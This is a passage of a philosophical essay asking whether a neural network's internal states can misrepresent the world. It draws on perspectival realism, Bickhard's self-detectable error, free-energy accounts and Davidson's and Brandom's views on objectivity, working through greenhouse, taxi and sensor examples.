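Ruyant calls a norm perspectival only if we can't state it without referring to a particular community, its abilities or its concepts. Differences in convention don't qualify. English speakers say "snow" and Spanish speakers say "nieve", but that doesn't make snow relative to a language. The greenhouse categories aren't perspectival either, because we can state the cuts in degrees without mentioning the networks. Many categories that seem to depend on a system's standpoint may likewise concern something anyone could measure, even though training explains why the system has them.

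Other categories are harder to separate from the system. Suppose the watering network had a state for temperatures at which its own sprinklers waste water. We could define this category by describing the sprinklers as well as the air. Ruyant objects to this kind of description because it replaces the original target with a larger one that includes the user. His objection bears more on whether the category is perspectival than on whether the state can be wrong. Whether the sprinklers waste water at 12 degrees is a fact about the sprinklers and the greenhouse, and the network can misrepresent it.

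### Colors, planets and perspectival truth

Ruyant's paper is part of a debate about perspectival realism, the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some human standpoint but is still about a world that exists independently of us. Ronald Giere, who developed the modern version, began with color vision, and *Models and perspectives on stage* (Brown, 2009) summarizes his reasoning. Most people have three types of cone cell in the eye, while some people see only in black and white. The two groups see the same objects differently, and Giere thinks neither experience is uniquely correct. People with three types of cone can distinguish things that the others can't, but the two groups' experiences don't contradict each other.

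Giere extends this to instruments and theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* gives his example of brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, and a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Each responds to only some features of the brain, and researchers choose between them according to their interests. Giere thinks scientific models are selective in the same way. In his view, we can claim that a model resembles its target in certain respects, closely enough for our purposes, but not that it is true.

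So far this fits the greenhouse example well, but Giere also holds that claims to truth are always relative to a perspective. Massimi (2017) explains in *Perspectivism* that this makes what was true for Ptolemy false for Copernicus, and she asks whether this view is closer to relativism than to realism. If "the sun goes around the earth" was true relative to Ptolemy's perspective, he made no mistake. The greenhouse example doesn't require truth to be relative. "Mild" is the watering network's category, but someone who uses only the alarm network can still agree that the air is between 10 and 20 degrees.

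*Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* describes the two roles that scientific perspectives have in Massimi's own account, as a context of use and a context of assessment. In the context of use, a community sets standards for its claims, such as accuracy and testability. Meeting those standards isn't enough to make a claim true across perspectives. Other communities can also assess whether the claim still meets those standards, and they may have new evidence. Suppose an astronomer in Ptolemy's tradition tries to predict where Mars will appear tonight, to within the precision of the naked eye. Astronomers with telescopes can check whether he achieved that precision, even though they reject his theory.

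Researchers do something similar when they check a network's internal states against a city map that the network never received. Massimi's account suggests that we can fairly use our thermometer to find out that "mild" is wrong at 25 degrees. But we shouldn't call the state inaccurate for failing to separate 12 from 17, because it never had to meet that standard.

It is less clear how often scientists assess one another in this way. In a critical notice of Massimi's later book, Potochnik doubts that negotiation between perspectives is common, because Massimi defines them very broadly, to include a community's knowledge, technology and methods. Ruyant has a different reservation. He reads Massimi's truth conditions as standards of justification, which a claim can meet without being true.

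### Different perspectives or partial pictures?

Critics of perspectivism think cases like the greenhouse need no special theory of truth. Ruyant reports a dilemma from Margaret Morrison. If two models that seem incompatible describe different aspects of a target, each is partial, and an ordinary realist can accept both. If they describe the same aspects and still disagree, calling them perspectives only renames instrumentalism, the view that models are useful tools rather than descriptions of reality.

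In one of her cases, Euler's model treats water as having no viscosity, or internal friction, while Prandtl's model includes it. Euler's model applies to large bodies of water away from solid surfaces, and Prandtl's applies near those surfaces, where friction matters. Ruyant concedes that this difference seems to come from the water's surroundings and not from the people using the models. The atomic nucleus is a harder case. Physicists have about thirty models of it, some treating it as a drop of liquid and others as a set of shells. According to Massimi's summary of Morrison, these models are inconsistent with one another and leave basic questions about the nuclear force unanswered, even when taken together. Morrison concludes that this is a scientific problem, which no philosophical position can solve.

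Anjan Chakravartty raises the related objection that when people detect the same thing by several methods, we usually take their agreement as evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on any of the methods. He also thinks results relative to an instrument can reveal an object's dispositions, meaning how it would behave under certain conditions. On this view, a tomato is disposed to look red to people with three types of cone. Someone who sees only in black and white can know this too, so the knowledge is partial but not perspectival.

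Perspectivists have several replies. Alexander Rueger proposes that properties that seem to belong to the target alone are really relations, so the nucleus could be like a drop in relation to one kind of measurement and like a set of shells in relation to another. Ruyant defends a similar idea against Chakravartty. He argues that a disposition is also perspectival if we can describe the conditions that trigger it only by referring to a community's practices and concepts. He admits that this position comes close to structural realism, the view that theories are right about the structure of the world even if they are wrong about what has that structure. In *Scientific perspectivism*, Massimi (2012) argues that perspectivism is mainly about how we gain knowledge, whereas her critics assume that it is about what kind of facts we know.

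Ruyant thinks the most coherent option may be full perspectivism. If a gas consists of molecules only from some perspective, it is hard to see how a model of those molecules could apply independently of any perspective. A full perspectivist can still explain how scientists compare results, because two communities may belong to a broader context with some shared norms. But that broader context is also a perspective, and Ruyant concludes that full perspectivism isn't a form of realism.

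These replies don't clearly show that perspectivism is better than ordinary realism, but a learned representation can be accurate even if the critics are right. "Mild" and "low" are both true, partial descriptions of the same air in categories that come from training, which is all the compatibility claim requires. Relevance perspectivism doesn't easily explain how two incompatible models of the same target could both be accurate, but we don't need that result, because when "cold" and "high" are active together, we want to say that one of the networks is wrong.

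### When no state fits

A scheme may also have no state that fits its target, so a system that uses it makes what Cummins calls a forced error. One of his examples in *More about Error* is the Fahrenheit scale, which can't represent ratios of temperature. The number 80 is twice 40, but 80°F is only about 8% hotter than 40°F when measured from absolute zero.

Suppose the greenhouse has a display that can show only 10, 20 or 30 degrees. At 12 degrees every possible reading is false, although 10 is the closest. At 15 degrees, 10 and 20 are equally close, so there is no best reading. The watering network seems to do better, because "mild" is true at 12 degrees. Yet if its target is the exact temperature, Cummins's definition counts "mild" as a forced error too, since none of the network's states represents exactly 12. It seems better to call such a state imprecise, because it leaves out detail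 without misrepresenting the air.

A scheme can force errors however carefully someone uses it. For example, no flat map of the globe can show all distances at a single scale. The North Pole and two points on the equator a quarter of the way around the world from each other are all about 10,000 km apart, so on a flat map drawn to scale they form a triangle with equal sides. The point on the equator halfway between the two is also about 10,000 km from the pole, but on the map it has to lie at the middle of one side of the triangle, only about 8,660 km from the pole (10,000 × √3/2).

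Mapmakers can choose which errors to accept. The Mercator map keeps compass directions correct, but at latitude φ it enlarges areas by a factor of

1 / cos² φ

A Mercator map multiplies areas by 1 at the equator, 4 at 60 degrees latitude and about 8.5 at 70 degrees. Africa is roughly 14 times as large as Greenland, but the two look similar in size on the map. Brown compares this map with the Robinson map, which is meant to give a better overall picture of the sizes and shapes of continents. The two maps conflict if we use both to compare the sizes of Greenland and Africa. If each map has its own purpose, the conflict may disappear, because a sailor who reads only compass directions from a Mercator map draws no conclusions about area.

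Ruyant calls a model accurate if the inferences that its users may draw from it lead to true conclusions. For sailors, those inferences concern direction, so the Mercator map is accurate. But no flat map can accurately represent all distances on the globe. A network that stored each city as a point on a plane would have the same limitation however long it trained. If it used three activations for each city instead of two, it could place the cities on a sphere.

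A scheme can also be adequate even though the system can't make full use of it. Cummins mentions that Galileo represented the distance a body travels as an area in a diagram, with time along one side and speed along the other. When acceleration varies, one edge of the figure is curved. The area still represents the distance correctly, but mathematicians of Galileo's time had no geometric way to compare such areas. Training could therefore improve a network by giving it new distinctions, helping it make better use of the ones it has, or making it pick the wrong state less often.

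### A world within the model?

The temperature example assumes that the networks' categories apply to the same air that we measure. A stronger view, which Fazi (2025) defends in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, denies this for language models. It draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind has built-in structures, such as space, time and certain basic concepts, that make experience possible and shape it. Fazi argues that language models likewise combine their internal representations into a unified whole. She attributes this unity to a structure rather than a self, and she doesn't claim that the models think as people do. But she holds that they construct "a representational world within", which has its own coherence and does not refer to our world.

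Fazi says that when a model hallucinates a citation, both the plausibility and the error exist only for human readers. For the model, its outputs are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings of representations". By this standard, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital makes no mistake as long as the answer fits its other internal states.

Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, criticizes an earlier statement of Fazi's view. He relies on a 1974 paper in which Donald Davidson attacked the idea that people could have wholly different conceptual schemes and so live in different worlds. Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so two schemes differ only if translation between them fails.

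Davidson argues that if translation failed completely, we would have no reason to think that the other party was using a language at all. If it fails only in places, we can identify those places only because we understand the rest. To interpret someone's words, we have to assume that she agrees with us about most things. Suppose a friend says that the cat is on the mat, and we find only a picture of a cat printed on the doormat. We can work out what she meant, or decide that she was wrong, because we already understand most of what she says. Davidson therefore thinks that speakers who seem to live in different worlds may differ only in the words they use.

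Denson applies this to language models, arguing that we can call an output a hallucination only if we take most of the model's output to concern the same things we talk about. Otherwise we would have no grounds for calling it an error rather than a true report about somewhere else. He thinks models refer to our world indirectly, through the people who wrote their training data, though he doesn't claim that models believe what they write. Fazi had noted that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson replies that a model trained on enough writing from that coast might associate the word with such memories as well as most speakers do.

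Fazi answers that humans and models share tokens but need not share meanings. She imagines aliens who contact Earth. They would approach us from their own world, and both sides would have to build a common space for cooperation. She therefore counts three worlds: the machine's, ours and a shared one. She also argues that Davidson misread Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, the philosophers of science he was criticizing. Kuhn later said that translation between theories fails only for particular groups of related terms, and Feyerabend thought people could overcome the failure through practice and immersion. Comparing different schemes is therefore difficult but possible, and Fazi denies that her view is relativist.

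This defense seems to weaken her original claim. Davidson allows local failures of translation, and they don't give a model a separate world. For example, Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" differ from the researchers' black and white, but researchers can convert one pair into the other, and both describe the same board.

Denson's argument is also limited, because it concerns what readers must assume to interpret text, and a network might produce readable text from internal states that represent only patterns of words. Denson himself says that we cannot translate between language and the processing inside a model. Experiments on a network's internal states are better evidence of what they represent. Where those experiments have worked best, the states correspond to discs and street corners that we can identify for ourselves, which is hard to explain if each network has a self-contained world.

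### Categories redrawn after the fact

The compatibility claim is harder to defend for a scheme whose categories may change after each use. Suppose the watering network's "hot" state becomes active at 12 degrees, and someone defends it by saying that 12 degrees must count as hot for this network. The table compares three ways of judging the same four readings.

| Temperature | Active state | "Hot" means above 20 | "Hot" means 12 or above | Each state means whatever activates it |
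|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | cold | correct | correct | correct |
| 12 | hot | wrong | correct | correct |
| 14 | mild | correct | wrong | correct |
| 24 | hot | correct | correct | correct |

Lowering the cutoff for "hot" to 12 degrees makes one reading correct and another wrong, because 14 degrees now counts as hot. But if we redraw the categories whenever a reading doesn't fit, no reading can ever be wrong. Even if the network classed 12 degrees as hot in the afternoon but not in the morning, we could say that "hot" covers 12 degrees only in the afternoon.

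Ruyant's distinction explains the problem. If the norms of relevance become so strict that they match the norms of accuracy, every model is accurate whenever it represents anything, and every theory is trivially true, whatever the world is like. The same has happened in the last column of the table, where the temperature no longer determines which state is correct. We therefore can't infer anything about the temperature from the "hot" state until we have checked a thermometer. With fixed cuts, we can infer from the "hot" state that the temperature is above 20 degrees without checking.

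Redrawing the categories after each reading removes errors, unlike a kind of reinterpretation that philosophers discuss. Massimi describes an argument by Hilary Putnam in which "cat*" refers to cherries and "mat*" to trees, yet "A cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the situations where "A cat is on a mat" is true. Putnam's reinterpretation raises doubts about what the words refer to, but false sentences remain false.

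A representation that depends on the system's own categories can therefore be accurate only if something fixes those categories independently of the occasion we are judging. The categories can come from the system's training, and they can be ones that no person would use. They can also change. Ruyant accepts that scientists sometimes respond to a theory's failures by limiting what it applies to, as we might limit Euler's model to water away from solid surfaces. This is legitimate because the model can still fail in its smaller domain, in ways we can describe in advance.

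For a trained network, researchers could choose the categories that best predict its states on new readings. If "above 20" predicts the "hot" state best, an isolated activation at 12 degrees is an error. But suppose the state is also active at 12 degrees whenever the air is humid. The category "above 20, or about 12 and humid" would then predict the state on new readings better, and nobody would have to redraw it afterwards. Error would still be possible, for example if the state became active at 12 degrees on a dry day. Under this category, however, the activations at 12 degrees in humid air are correct.

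The category's oddness alone is no reason to reject it, since we have allowed the network to have categories that no person would choose. We have to look at the state's effects to say that the network is mistaken on humid days. If "hot" makes the network water the seedlings heavily, and at 12 degrees in humid air this rots their roots, the network has treated cool, damp air as if it were hot. That is a failure if the network is supposed to keep the seedlings alive, but we cannot tell from its categories whether that is its purpose.

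## Can a system supply its own standard of error?

If the greenhouse network waters the seedlings until their roots rot, it has failed by the gardener's standard. We might hope to call its "hot" state mistaken without referring to the gardener, because the network could make predictions that turn out false. Suppose it predicts that the soil will be dry an hour after watering, and the moisture sensor then reads "wet". The network could detect this mismatch on its own. An internal standard of error would rely on such mismatches, not on what training selected a state for or what people want from the network.

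### Bickhard's demand

Most theories of representation try to explain how a state can be wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard also requires that the system be able to detect that its state is wrong. He calls this requirement system detectable error. Bickhard (2008) adds in *The interactivist model* that the detection can be fallible and occasional.

Bickhard argues that if only an outside observer could find a state wrong, the state represents something only for that observer. For example, a frog's fly state may become active when a pebble moves past. If the error depends on what evolution selected the state for, the frog would have to know the history of its own brain to detect it. If the error depends on how the state's causes depend on one another, as Fodor's theory holds, the frog would have to know about those dependences. Bickhard also doubts that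 meeting Fodor's condition of asymmetric dependence makes something a representation. A poison can act on a cell by imitating a molecule that normally docks there. The poison works only because the normal molecule does, and not the reverse, so the dependence is asymmetric. But in his view the cell has no representations, so it can't misrepresent anything.

Bickhard connects his demand to learning and to an old skeptical argument. A person checking her idea of a tree would have to compare it with the tree, but she has access to the tree only through her own representations. If this argument succeeds, no system can detect its own errors, so none can learn from them. Since animals do learn, he thinks the fault must lie in the theories of representation that can't answer the skeptic.

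His solution is for the system to compare the internal state it expected with the one it actually enters. The frog has several actions available, such as flicking its tongue or jumping into the water, and its nervous system links each one to an internal state that should follow. For the tongue flick, this might be the state the frog is in after swallowing. The link can be something like a pointer in a computer program, so it needs no representation of flies. When the frog acts, it either enters the expected state or doesn't, and a failure can affect what it does next. The expectation presupposes that the surroundings will support the action, so a failure means that at least one such presupposition was false. On this account, the frog represents a chance to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly.

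This avoids one of the problems with the greenhouse network's categories. The expected outcome is set before the frog acts, so nobody can change it afterwards to fit what happened.

Bickhard also needs a reason to call an unexpected outcome a failure and not just a different outcome. He finds it in processes that keep themselves going. A flame produces the heat it needs to keep burning, and in his terms whatever helps a process continue in this way serves a function. The frog's actions serve a function if they help keep the frog alive. This standard doesn't depend on history, so he accepts that the heart of a lion that had just popped into existence would serve a function. The standard is harder to apply to the taxi network, whose parameters stay the same whether or not it produces legal turns, so it is unclear what those turns would help to maintain. Bickhard thinks that machines can have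 the kind of representations he describes, but that a network trained only to classify patterns does not.

The argument from learning supports less than he claims. A system can learn only if some of its errors affect it, but that doesn't mean it must be able to check every state that can be wrong. Success is also weak evidence that the presuppositions were true. For example, a frog that swallows a pellet may enter the expected state even though the pellet doesn't feed it. The frog then has no sign of a problem unless some later expectation fails.

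### Salt, sugar and error units

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, apply Bickhard's demand to neural networks. In their example, a network classifies a young face with painted-on wrinkles as old. In their view, the network makes no mistake from its own perspective, because it may have learned only to detect wrinkles, and the picture does contain wrinkles. By contrast, someone who mistakes a rope for a snake assumes that it can move and bite, and can later find out that it can't.

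They simulated a small network that can make discoveries of this kind. Its "salt" state works like a hypothesis that pairs looking with white and tasting with salty. White grains can activate the state. If the system then tastes the grains and "salty" stays inactive, the pairing of tasting with salty is only half complete, and this activates an error unit. Other error units become active when something is present that shouldn't be. Together, the error units inhibit the "salt" state, and a competing "sugar" state can take over.

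The simulation shows that a network can correct itself without labels, but not that a state is an error only if the network can correct it. If we deleted the error units, the network could receive the taste of sugar as input and still treat it as salt. If a state were mistaken only when the system could detect the mistake, deleting the units would turn a mistake into a correct representation. It seems more plausible that the state would be as wrong as before and the network would be unable to detect the error.

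Even with the error units intact, a salt substitute that looked white and tasted salty would activate none of them. The state is correct if it means "white and salty" but wrong if it means "sodium chloride", and looking and tasting will never reveal that error. The circuit alone doesn't determine which of these the state means.

### Judging a state by its predictions

One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed a simpler internal standard, on which a state is mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions. Suppose someone's horse state becomes active when she looks at a cow in the dark. If she confidently predicts that a flashlight will show a horse, and it shows a cow, she was wrong. If she instead predicts a 50% chance of brown fur and a 50% chance of black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what her state means.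 The reader also wants to allow for mistakes about things with no bearing on survival, such as taking a comet for a star.

This is an attractive answer to the disjunction problem because it uses the system's own predictions to decide between "horse" and "horse or cow at night", but it works only for systems that make suitable predictions. An image network that outputs only the word "horse" doesn't predict what a flashlight would show.

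The proposal is also less internal than it looks. The observer's predictions determine what would count as a mistake, but whether she has made one depends on what the animal is. Even if nobody turns on the flashlight and discovers that her prediction was bad, the animal is still a cow, and a flashlight would have shown that.

Another reader drops the animal example and tentatively holds that none of their own beliefs are directly about the real world, only about how past and current observations will affect future ones. Wentworth replied that this was much closer to his own view, and that he and Petersen argue about it occasionally. On this view, a system that predicts every observation correctly cannot be wrong about anything else.

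### Free energy

The most developed internal standard comes from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction error, the difference between what it predicts and what it receives. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016) argues that the models in this theory are genuine representations, partly because they allow a system to detect its own errors. *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (Kiefer and Hohwy, 2017) proposes a way to measure those errors.

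On their account, a system has a generative model, which goes from possible causes to the input each would produce. To perceive, the system has to work backwards from an input to its likely causes. An exact calculation is often too hard, so the system uses an approximate answer and improves it by lowering a quantity known as free energy:

F = KL(q(z) || p(z|x)) − log p(x)

Here z is a hidden state of the world, such as whether a dog is in its pen, and x is the input. The function p is the system's own generative model, which assigns a probability to every combination of hidden state and input. From this model we can derive p(z|x), the probability of each hidden state given x. The function q(z) is the system's current estimate of that probability.

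The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate departs from the model:

KL(q(z) || p(z|x)) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z|x)]

The sum runs over the hidden states and is 0 if q(z) and p(z|x) match and positive otherwise. The second term, −log p(x), is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the input a low probability. The taxi network's training loss for each turn had the same form.

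Since p(z|x) equals p(x, z)/p(x), we can combine the two terms:

F = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(x, z)]

A system can calculate free energy from its estimate, its model and the input x it has received. The world affects free energy only by supplying x, and the formula has no term for how often each hidden state really occurs.

Kiefer and Hohwy propose the first term as a measure of misrepresentation. If q makes it most probable that the dog is out for a walk, but p(z|x) favors the pen, the system misrepresents by this measure. If the dog really is out for a walk, though, the model is wrong and the measure counts a correct estimate as a misrepresentation. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that it measures misrepresentation only relative to the system's own model. For misrepresentation of the world itself, they add an external measure, KL(p(z|x) || c(z)), where c gives the actual probabilities. An outside observer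 could in principle calculate it, but the system can't, because it has no access to c.

### An error that the readings reveal

Two small examples show how much a system can discover without c. In both, the world is in hidden state A or B, drawn independently for each reading, and a sensor reads 1 or 0. The last row gives the average surprise at the actual readings, using natural logarithms.

| | First example: truth | First example: model | Second example: truth | Second example: model |
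|---|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 10% | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Sensor reads 1 in A cases | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Sensor reads 1 in B cases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensor reads 1 overall | 26% | 74% | 32% | 32% |
| Probability of A after a 1 | 31% | 97% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Average surprise | 0.57 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In the first example, the model is right about the sensor but wrong about how often A occurs. It predicts that 74% of the readings will be 1 (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), but only 26% are. After a few dozen readings, chance no longer plausibly explains the difference. The system can conclude that its model is wrong without anyone telling it when A occurred.

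The first term of free energy doesn't show this error. When the sensor reads 1, the model puts the probability of A at 97%. If the system's estimate is also 97%, the first term is 0 and the free energy equals the surprise, 0.30. If the estimate were the correct 31%, the first term would be 1.89 and the free energy 2.19. As long as the model stays fixed, lowering free energy moves the estimate away from the correct value. To fix the error, the system has to change the model, and the evidence for doing so is in the surprise.

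The readings also don't determine which part of the model to change. The right repair is to lower the frequency of A to 10%. But the system could keep A at 90% and reverse its model of the sensor instead, so that the sensor reads 1 in 20% of A cases and 80% of B cases. This model also predicts that 26% of readings will be 1. It is the true model with the names A and B swapped, so we could call it badly wrong about A, or we could decide that its A state now represents B. The models that learned the names of towns from a faulty atlas raised the same problem.

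### An error that the readings never reveal

In the second example, the model contains two errors that cancel out. It puts the frequency of A at 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the probability that the sensor reads 1 in A cases at 0.5 instead of 0.8. The true share of ones (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) and the predicted share (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) are both 32%. Because the draws are independent, every series of readings has the same probability under the model as in reality, so no number of readings can reveal the errors.

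The model is still wrong about A. After a reading of 1, the true probability of A is 50%, but the model gives 62.5%. After a reading of 0, the true probability is about 6%, but the model gives 29%. If the system's estimates follow its model, the first term of free energy is always 0, and the average surprise is as low as any model could make it. The external measure, however, is about 0.03 after a reading of 1 and 0.27 after a reading of 0.

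People can get into a similar position when they misunderstand their instruments. Another reply to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes ghost hunters whose readings are consistent with a ghost being present. They have learned to draw the wrong conclusion from such readings, so more readings that fit the same false picture won't correct their mistake.

Kiefer and Hohwy grant that two very different sets of causes could produce the same inputs, but they consider the chance of this negligible in real cases. They therefore expect the internal measure to follow the external one over time, as sensory input corrects the model.

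Richer input helps. With one reading per draw, the system can match its model only to the share of ones, but the model has three numbers to set. Suppose the sensor can take two independent readings before the hidden state changes. Both will be 1 in 16% of cases, whereas the model predicts 12.4%, so the system can detect its error. Some false models would still predict both the share of ones and the share of double ones correctly. One such model puts A at 50% and has the sensor reading 1 in 56% of A cases and 8% of B cases. A third reading would rule out that model too. If the system is right that there are two hidden states and that the readings are independent within each, only the true model and the same model with A and B swapped would remain.

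In a more natural example, Kiefer and Hohwy describe a system that has a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis where we have two. In poor light, this hypothesis may predict the input as well as "sheep" does. Over time it will do worse, because dogs and sheep differ in size and face shape, and the system describes both with one bell curve. If dogs' faces cluster around 2 on some scale and sheep's around 8, the curve will center on 5, where few animals fall. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation. This seems right for the bell curve, which makes a false prediction about faces, but it doesn't follow for every coarse category. A hypothesis that covered both animals but predicted two clusters would leave out a distinction without getting the faces wrong, just as "mild" leaves out the exact temperature.

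Undetectable errors are also probably not negligible in learned models, since mistakes in the training data, like the one in the faulty atlas, can produce them. Whether an error is detectable depends on whether the inputs vary with the part of the world that the model represents incorrectly.

Kiefer and Hohwy argue that misrepresentation requires an independent standard of comparison. They hold that a model represents a possible world with a structure like its own. If each model represented only the world that matched it exactly, they point out, no model could misrepresent anything. In their view, the standard needn't be the actual world and could be a world described in a story.

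### Seeming right and being right

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an argument that bears on purely internal standards. He imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation and writing "S" on each day he has it. He can't define "S" in words, so he tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes the sign. This would help only if it made him remember the connection correctly in the future. But on a later day, he has only his impression that this is S again. Nothing separates a correct use of the sign from one that merely seems correct to him. Wittgenstein concludes that if "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", we can't talk about "right" here at all.

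A few sections later, he compares a similar check to buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure its reports are true. The comparison can also be applied to the first term of free energy, which checks the system's estimate against the system's own model, and to a network's success at predicting its own next internal state. As we saw, a network that gave every street corner the same internal state would pass that prediction test.

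The best reply on behalf of an internal standard is that a predictive system can be tested against later readings, whereas the diarist has only his present impression. The system makes its prediction before the next reading arrives and doesn't control what that reading will be. In the first sensor example, the system produced a figure of 74%, and the readings went against it. Bickhard's frog can likewise expect to swallow something and fail. In both cases, what seems right to the system can turn out to be wrong without an outside observer judging the result. This answers Wittgenstein's argument as far as detectable errors are concerned, but it does so by making the test depend partly on the world outside the system.

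The second example is harder for the internalist, because the model will always seem right. The internalist could say that it contains no error. If the system's states concern only future readings, as the reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue suggests about beliefs, the model is correct about everything it represents. This view is consistent, but it also implies that the system in the first example is wrong only about the share of ones, not about how often A occurs. The internalist set out to explain how a state could misrepresent A, and on this view no state represents A.

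A better option is to appeal to what the system would discover if it could make more observations. On this view, the model is mistaken because two readings from each draw would have revealed the error. But they would have revealed it only because A occurs 20% of the time and the sensor behaves as it does. Those facts about the world hold whether or not a second reading is taken.

Suppose the sensor takes one reading from each draw on Monday, and engineers upgrade it on Tuesday so that it takes two. The system soon finds that it has been overestimating the probability of A after a reading of 1. The upgrade allowed the system to find an error that it was already making on Monday, when the model, the sensor's reliability and the frequency of A were all the same.

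### What internal checks can do

Internal checks can show that a model is wrong without access to the right answer, if the error affects the system's inputs. They can guide learning, and they can rule out more false models when the system looks again, uses another sense or acts on what it expects. They can't always show which part of the model is wrong, and a model can pass them and still be inaccurate. A system's ability to detect an error also isn't what makes it an error, since we can add or remove that ability without changing how well the model fits its target.

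The taxi network has very little to check itself against. When it generates a ride, each turn it produces becomes part of its own input, and it gets no signal when a street doesn't exist. If the state for corner B replaces the state for A while the taxi is still at A, and the network makes an illegal turn, the ride continues. The B state leads to that turn even if, as Bickhard could say, the error is one for the researchers and not for the network. He would be right that the network can't learn from it during the ride. If the researchers added a signal for blocked streets, a suitably trained network could discover for itself that the taxi was not at B.

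## Must the standard of error be independent of every standpoint?

The taxi network can mistake corner A for corner B without receiving any sign of the error, so its own output can't be the standard for whether it has made a mistake. Whether it follows that the standard can't belong to anyone, whether a network, a researcher or a whole community, depends on what the standard is supposed to be independent of.

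### Four kinds of independence

The table applies four meanings of "independent" to a ride that has reached A while the B state is the most active.

| The standard is independent of | What this means for the taxi |
|---|---|
| The state being judged | Activity in the B state doesn't put the taxi at B |
| Everything the system can check | The taxi is at A even if no later input would reveal it |
| What any interpreter or community accepts | The taxi is at A even if everyone who studies the ride believes it is at B |
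| Every scheme of categories | The taxi is in the wrong place however we divide up Manhattan, or if we don't divide it up at all |

The taxi's location easily passes the first three tests. A ride's origin and series of moves determine the corner where the taxi ends up. Suppose a bug in the researchers' software writes "B" in the log, and everyone who reads the log agrees with the network that the taxi is at B. The moves still lead to A, whether or not anyone counts them again.

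We couldn't, however, describe a mistake without some scheme of categories. "The taxi is at A, not B" relies on a division of the city into corners. We could use latitude and longitude instead, but that is another scheme, and we would have to decide how close to a junction counts as being there. The standard can still be independent in a weaker sense, because choosing a scheme doesn't determine which corner the taxi is at.

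The location is also only half of the standard, because the B state is wrong only if its content is corner B and its target is the taxi's current corner. Someone could accept everything above about the location and still say that the content and the target come from the researchers. Most of the disagreement among philosophers is about the content and the target.

### Davidson's triangle

Davidson argues in *The Second Person* that a creature entirely on its own could not be wrong about anything, because its responses would not be about anything definite. He begins with a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. We say that the dog responds to the bell, but it would respond the same way if something else made the air vibrate, or if someone stimulated the right nerves. Nerve stimulation even seems a better candidate for the stimulus, since something can always interrupt the path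 from the bell to the dog.

Davidson thinks we pick out the bell because we naturally group ringing bells together. Similarly, when a child learns to say "table", the child finds tables alike, we find tables alike, and we find the child's responses to tables alike. A line from the child and a line from us meet at the table, which is where we locate the cause. He calls this triangulation. He thinks that without a second creature there is no fact about what the first is responding to, not just that we would be unable to find it out.

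Triangulation also explains how error becomes possible. Each creature learns to expect an object when it sees the other react, and sometimes the object isn't there. But Davidson thinks a creature has beliefs only if it also understands that a belief can be false, and he thinks this takes language. A mouse can tell cats from trees, but it has no concept of a cat because it can't understand having mistaken something for one. By this standard, the taxi network doesn't have false beliefs either.

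If Davidson's argument works, error requires a second standpoint, but neither standpoint's verdict is the standard. Davidson says that other people may sometimes be wrong, and that agreement doesn't define truth but "creates the space for its application". Whether an utterance is true depends only on what the words mean and how the world is. His view therefore supports a standard independent of what a community accepts, but not one that could exist without any community.

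Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, doubts that error requires a second thinker. Suppose someone seems to see a man on a hillside, walks closer, and finds a withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. The contrast between her two views already gives her a use for the idea of a false belief. Even if a second thinker were necessary, it might not need a language. We readily say that a dog barking up the wrong tree is mistaken about where the squirrel is.

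Ludwig also argues that a second creature does little to determine what the first is responding to. If two people watching the news on television cry out at the same moment, their cries have many causes in common, including the light from the screen, the signal that reached the television and the events in the report. Likewise, when two people respond to a cow they are looking at, their responses have in common both the cow and whatever brought it into existence as causes.

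This objection seems right, and it also applies to networks. If two networks learn from the same taxi rides and both develop a B state, the two states correspond to the same corner, but also to the same strings of moves. We can't find out whether the states are about the corner or the moves by comparing the networks, but we might by editing the states of a single network.

### Brandom's two sets of books

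Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, also gives a social account of objectivity, but he doesn't let the community decide what is true. On his account, people in a conversation keep track of both the commitments each speaker takes herself to have and the commitments they think she really has. If Ann says that the taxi is at B, and Ben thinks that taxis can only go east from B, Ben takes Ann to be committed to the taxi's going east, even if she would deny it.

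Ben has to accept that other people keep books on him too. As Reinikainen, in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, explains, everyone distinguishes what is correct from what someone takes to be correct, and the distinction applies to everyone. So no perspective has the final say, including that of an ideal community. Brandom defends this by arguing that two inferences fail:

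If p, then I claim that p.

If I claim that p, then p.

If a statement's truth implied that I claim it, I would be omniscient, and if my claiming it implied its truth, I would be infallible. Neither implication holds. Let p be "the taxi is at B". "I make no claim about the taxi" conflicts with my claiming p but not with p, so p can be true without my claiming it. "The taxi is at A" conflicts with p but not with my claiming p, so I can claim p when it is false. The same reasoning works if we replace "I claim" with "everyone claims".

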